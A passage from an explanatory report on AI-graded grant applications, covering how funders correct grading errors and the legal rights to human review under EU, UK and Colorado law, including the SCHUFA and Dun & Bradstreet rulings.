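A bad rule has the same effect. Another insurer refused a 76-year-old a walking frame because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Its own criteria treated the two as similar and allowed only one every five years, a limit that the relevant Medicare rules don't contain. Approving that one walking frame would leave the rule in place for the next patient.

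The committee should record the cause of every mistake it finds, as well as the new result. Suppose an appeal reveals that a model gave low grades for partnerships because it couldn't read scanned letters. Staff search the files and find 60 applications with scanned letters, 35 of which the model rejected. Only eight of the 35 rejected applicants appealed. If the funder corrects only those eight applications, the mistake remains in the other 27. It should regrade all 60, because higher grades could also improve the ranking of the 25 that passed.

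If the rubric was wrong, the funder has to correct it and regrade the whole pool. It should first test the new rubric on old applications, since a hurried correction can introduce another mistake. The model should then regrade only the corrected criterion, because regrading the others would make some applications near the cut-off change places by chance. At Purdue's price, grading 1,000 applications five times would cost only about $100 in computing.

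Regrading can put applicants below the cut-off after they have already passed. England faced this problem on a much larger scale in 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel school exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, adjusted teachers' proposed grades with a formula that lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades students use to enter university. Within days of the results, the government abandoned the formula and let every student have the teacher's grade if it was higher, so nobody's grade fell and students didn't have to appeal individually. But the new grades were far more generous than those of earlier years, and universities had to find room for students they had already turned away.

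A funder can follow the same principle more cheaply after triage. It keeps the applicants who have already passed and adds those who pass under the corrected rubric, so it only has to pay for some additional reviews. After the awards, it has to draw on the reserve fund, which a large mistake may exhaust.

Corrections also have to be included in the data used to train the next model. La Caixa retrains its software every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the examples of weak proposals to include those that the software flagged and the checkers removed. If the checkers wrongly remove an unusual proposal and nobody appeals, it becomes an example of a weak proposal in the next year's training data. The foundation could leave out rejected proposals that no specialist has fully reviewed, and add those that specialists read as part of a random sample, with the specialists' grades.

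## The legal right to human review

Applicants sometimes have a legal right to human review, whether or not the funder offers it. The right depends mainly on how much a human contributed to the decision and how seriously the result affects the applicant. It also differs between the EU and the UK, which had much the same rule until February 2026.

### The EU rule and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

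The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it applies even if nobody complains. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, sets out three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

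A funder would have trouble with all three exceptions. Automated rejection is hard to justify as necessary when la Caixa has people check every proposal its software flags. Consent must be freely given, and a researcher who can't apply without agreeing has little choice. A public funder could rely on a law that authorises automated decisions, but only if its country has one with suitable safeguards.

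The EU amended its AI rules in July 2026 but did not change Article 22. But the European Commission proposed rewording the article in a separate package in November 2025, so a funder should check the current text before relying on an exception.

### When a grade is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

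The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, neither company could have been made to explain the refusal properly, since SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling matters to any funder that buys grades from a supplier. If a low grade nearly always leads to rejection, the grading may count as the decision even though the funder's own panel formally turns the applicant down.

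The ruling applies less clearly when a funder runs the model itself. The Court wanted to close a gap between separate organisations, and no such gap exists when the funder has both the grades and the method. But the Court's point about influence seems to apply equally to a single organisation. The Court also didn't set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Banks followed SCHUFA's low scores almost every time, whereas la Caixa's checkers upheld 62% of the software's flags.

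### The explanation an applicant can demand

In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. The information the credit agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. Sending them a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because most people couldn't understand either. But an organisation can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation.

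The word "actually" is a problem for model judges because a model's written reasons may not be what produced the grade. A funder that only forwards those reasons might not be giving the explanation the Court requires.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, describes another option, which is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A funder could do this by experiment. Suppose an applicant took two years off and the model gave her team a 3. Staff could remove the career break from a copy of her application and have the model grade both versions several times. If the original averages 3 and the edited copy averages 4, she learns that the break lowered the score by a point and has something specific to contest.

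Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal either. If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant can see. A funder should therefore make sure its contract with a supplier lets it obtain the prompt, the grades and the records of each run.

### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

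The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and its rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now make most such decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK regulator describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

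Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. An application that mentions an illness to explain a career break contains health data. If the model uses it, the funder needs the applicant's explicit consent or a specific legal justification based on substantial public interest. The funder may find it simpler to remove such passages before the model grades the application and have a person consider them.

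The most detailed account of what counts as meaningful is ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while it can still change
- consider the relevant information about the person
- understand how the system works and where it can go wrong
- have the authority to alter the result.

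This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions. But software that only applies a simple rule that a person chose isn't making a decision of its own. A minimum grade average like Purdue's would probably count as such a rule, but a model's score for initiative would not.

In one example from its guidance, the ICO considers a bank's credit limit decisions solely automated because a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. By the same reasoning, rejections are also solely automated in a scheme where models grade applications and people hear the appeals. Such a scheme can be lawful in the UK because the appeal is one of the safeguards, but in the EU the funder first needs one of the three exceptions.

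Most research funders accept appeals only about procedure, but neither the EU nor the UK text limits the right to contest a decision in this way. A funder that let software reject applicants would therefore probably have to hear objections to the grade itself. It couldn't leave those objections to another model, because applicants have a right to human intervention.

These tests may still change. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the Commission's 13 November report on online advertising, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice, and ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations defining which kinds of human involvement count.

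### Rules for admissions and hiring

The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These include analysing CVs and evaluating school exams (Euronews, 2025), as well as determining admission to universities. Under the text adopted in 2024, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to override the system's output, and its design must help them stay alert to automation bias.

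These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts CVs, is 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. Article 22 still applies, so a university can't treat the delay as permission to reject applicants automatically.

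The amendments also extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier for a university to check whether its model marks down some groups of applicants.

Research grants are not on the high-risk list, but a model that helps choose funded doctoral students might be covered if winning the funding also gets a student admitted.

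Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas including employment and education, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the law's focus as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

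Because a tool can materially influence a decision that a person makes, a Colorado employer can't avoid the law just by having a manager approve the software's choices. The EU and UK rules, by contrast, apply only to solely automated decisions.

### Three ways to reject an application

Suppose a rejection affects the applicant seriously enough for the EU and UK rules to apply. Whether it counts as a solely automated decision then depends on what people do before the notice goes out:

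| Arrangement | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A model rejects alone | Yes | Yes |
| A person approves a list of rejections unread | Yes, under the draft guidance | Probably |
| A person reads each flagged application | Probably not | Probably not, but the limits are unclear |

A funder isn't exempt from the rules just because its staff wrote the rubric, chose the cut-off and uploaded the files.

In the second case, the official hasn't looked at the information behind the decision, so the approval fails the ICO test. The answer under EU law is less certain because Article 22 doesn't define "solely", and neither CJEU case involved an employee who signs a list without reading the applications. But an official who accepts the whole list follows the model at least as closely as the banks followed SCHUFA's scores, so a signature probably doesn't take the decisions outside Article 22.

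La Caixa's screening is close to the third arrangement. Its checkers can overrule the software, and often do. Proposals that the software doesn't flag go on to specialist reviewers. This looks like meaningful human involvement, although the checks are quick, and neither court case establishes how carefully a person has to read.

Human review stops working if the reader has almost no time, as at Purdue, where readers had 12 seconds per applicant. It also fails if people read only the applications that the model scores highly, because nobody then takes part in rejecting the others. Reading a random sample of rejections changes the legal position only for the applications in the sample.

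If people read the applications only after applicants complain, as CRANE promised, they may correct the result, but the original rejections remain automated.

### Whether a research grant counts

The EU and UK rules protect individuals, but many grant applications formally come from a university or company. A funder could argue that it rejected the institution and made no decision about the researcher.

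This argument is strongest for a grant to a consortium of companies and weakest for a personal fellowship. A project grant that a university applies for on behalf of a named researcher falls in between. If the model grades the researcher's track record, it uses her personal data. The UK rules cover significant decisions "in relation to" a person that are based even partly on such data, and the CJEU also interprets "decision" broadly. A court could reasonably conclude that rejecting the university's application was also a decision about her.

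A proposal might still be personal data after names are removed. In its 2017 Nowak judgment, the CJEU held that a candidate's written exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, can be the candidate's personal data. A proposal by one researcher looks rather similar, though a text by a team of ten is harder to connect with any one member.

The rejection must also have a significant effect. The ICO doesn't mention research grants in its guidance, but it tells organisations to consider the effect on a person's finances, employment opportunities, education and reputation. A fellowship that pays someone's salary is close to a job, so rejection would probably qualify. The case is weaker for a professor with several other grants who is refused £10,000 for a short project.

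In the Dutch study of early-career researchers, applicants who narrowly won later gained far more funding than those who narrowly lost. This supports a broad view of which decisions count as significant, because a single rejection can matter a great deal at the start of a career, even if it would barely affect someone more established.

The GDPR's preamble uses automated recruitment as an example of a decision with significant effects, even though most job applicants have only a small chance of being hired. An early rejection by a funder could therefore also count as significant, even at la Caixa, where only about one proposal in twenty wins and an early rejection usually takes away a small chance.

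For most project grants, it is still unclear whether a rejection is a significant decision about an individual. CRANE's 2026 round took place after the new UK rules came into force, so if its rejections were such decisions, it had to tell the applicants about them and give them a way to contest the results. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably identify the people a decision seriously affects. For a funder, that would mean offering human review to all rejected applicants, because it can't easily tell whose career depends on the grant.

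### Signatures that change nothing

The main objection to these rules is that an organisation can satisfy them by having an official sign every rejection. The decision then no longer counts as automated, but the same people are rejected.

The UK regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence on automated decisions in hiring from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that most thought their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice employers were using it to make solely automated ones. These employers had volunteered to take part, so others may well be less careful.

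The regulator says that simply approving an automated decision doesn't count as human review. The reviewer must have real influence before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved. The wording of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* supports this reading. The act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions aren't entirely automated if a person had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. For other organisations, human involvement must be meaningful, so an unused opportunity shouldn't be enough.

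This deals with officials who don't read the applications, but not with those who read them and defer to the model anyway, as even experienced radiologists seem to have done in the mammogram experiment. An official who defers could still meet every condition in the guidance. An organisation's records can help reveal the problem, especially if they include the grade the reviewer gave before seeing the model's. But a reviewer who has agreed with 500 rejections in a row isn't necessarily careless, because the model may be very good.

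Once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the special rights to an explanation and to contest the decision no longer apply. An applicant rejected by a person after a five-minute check can therefore have fewer rights than one rejected by a model alone. Other laws may fill part of the gap. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that public bodies often have duties of transparency and human review even when a decision isn't solely automated. A funder can avoid the problem by giving every rejected applicant the same reasons and the same right of appeal, however much of the decision the model made.
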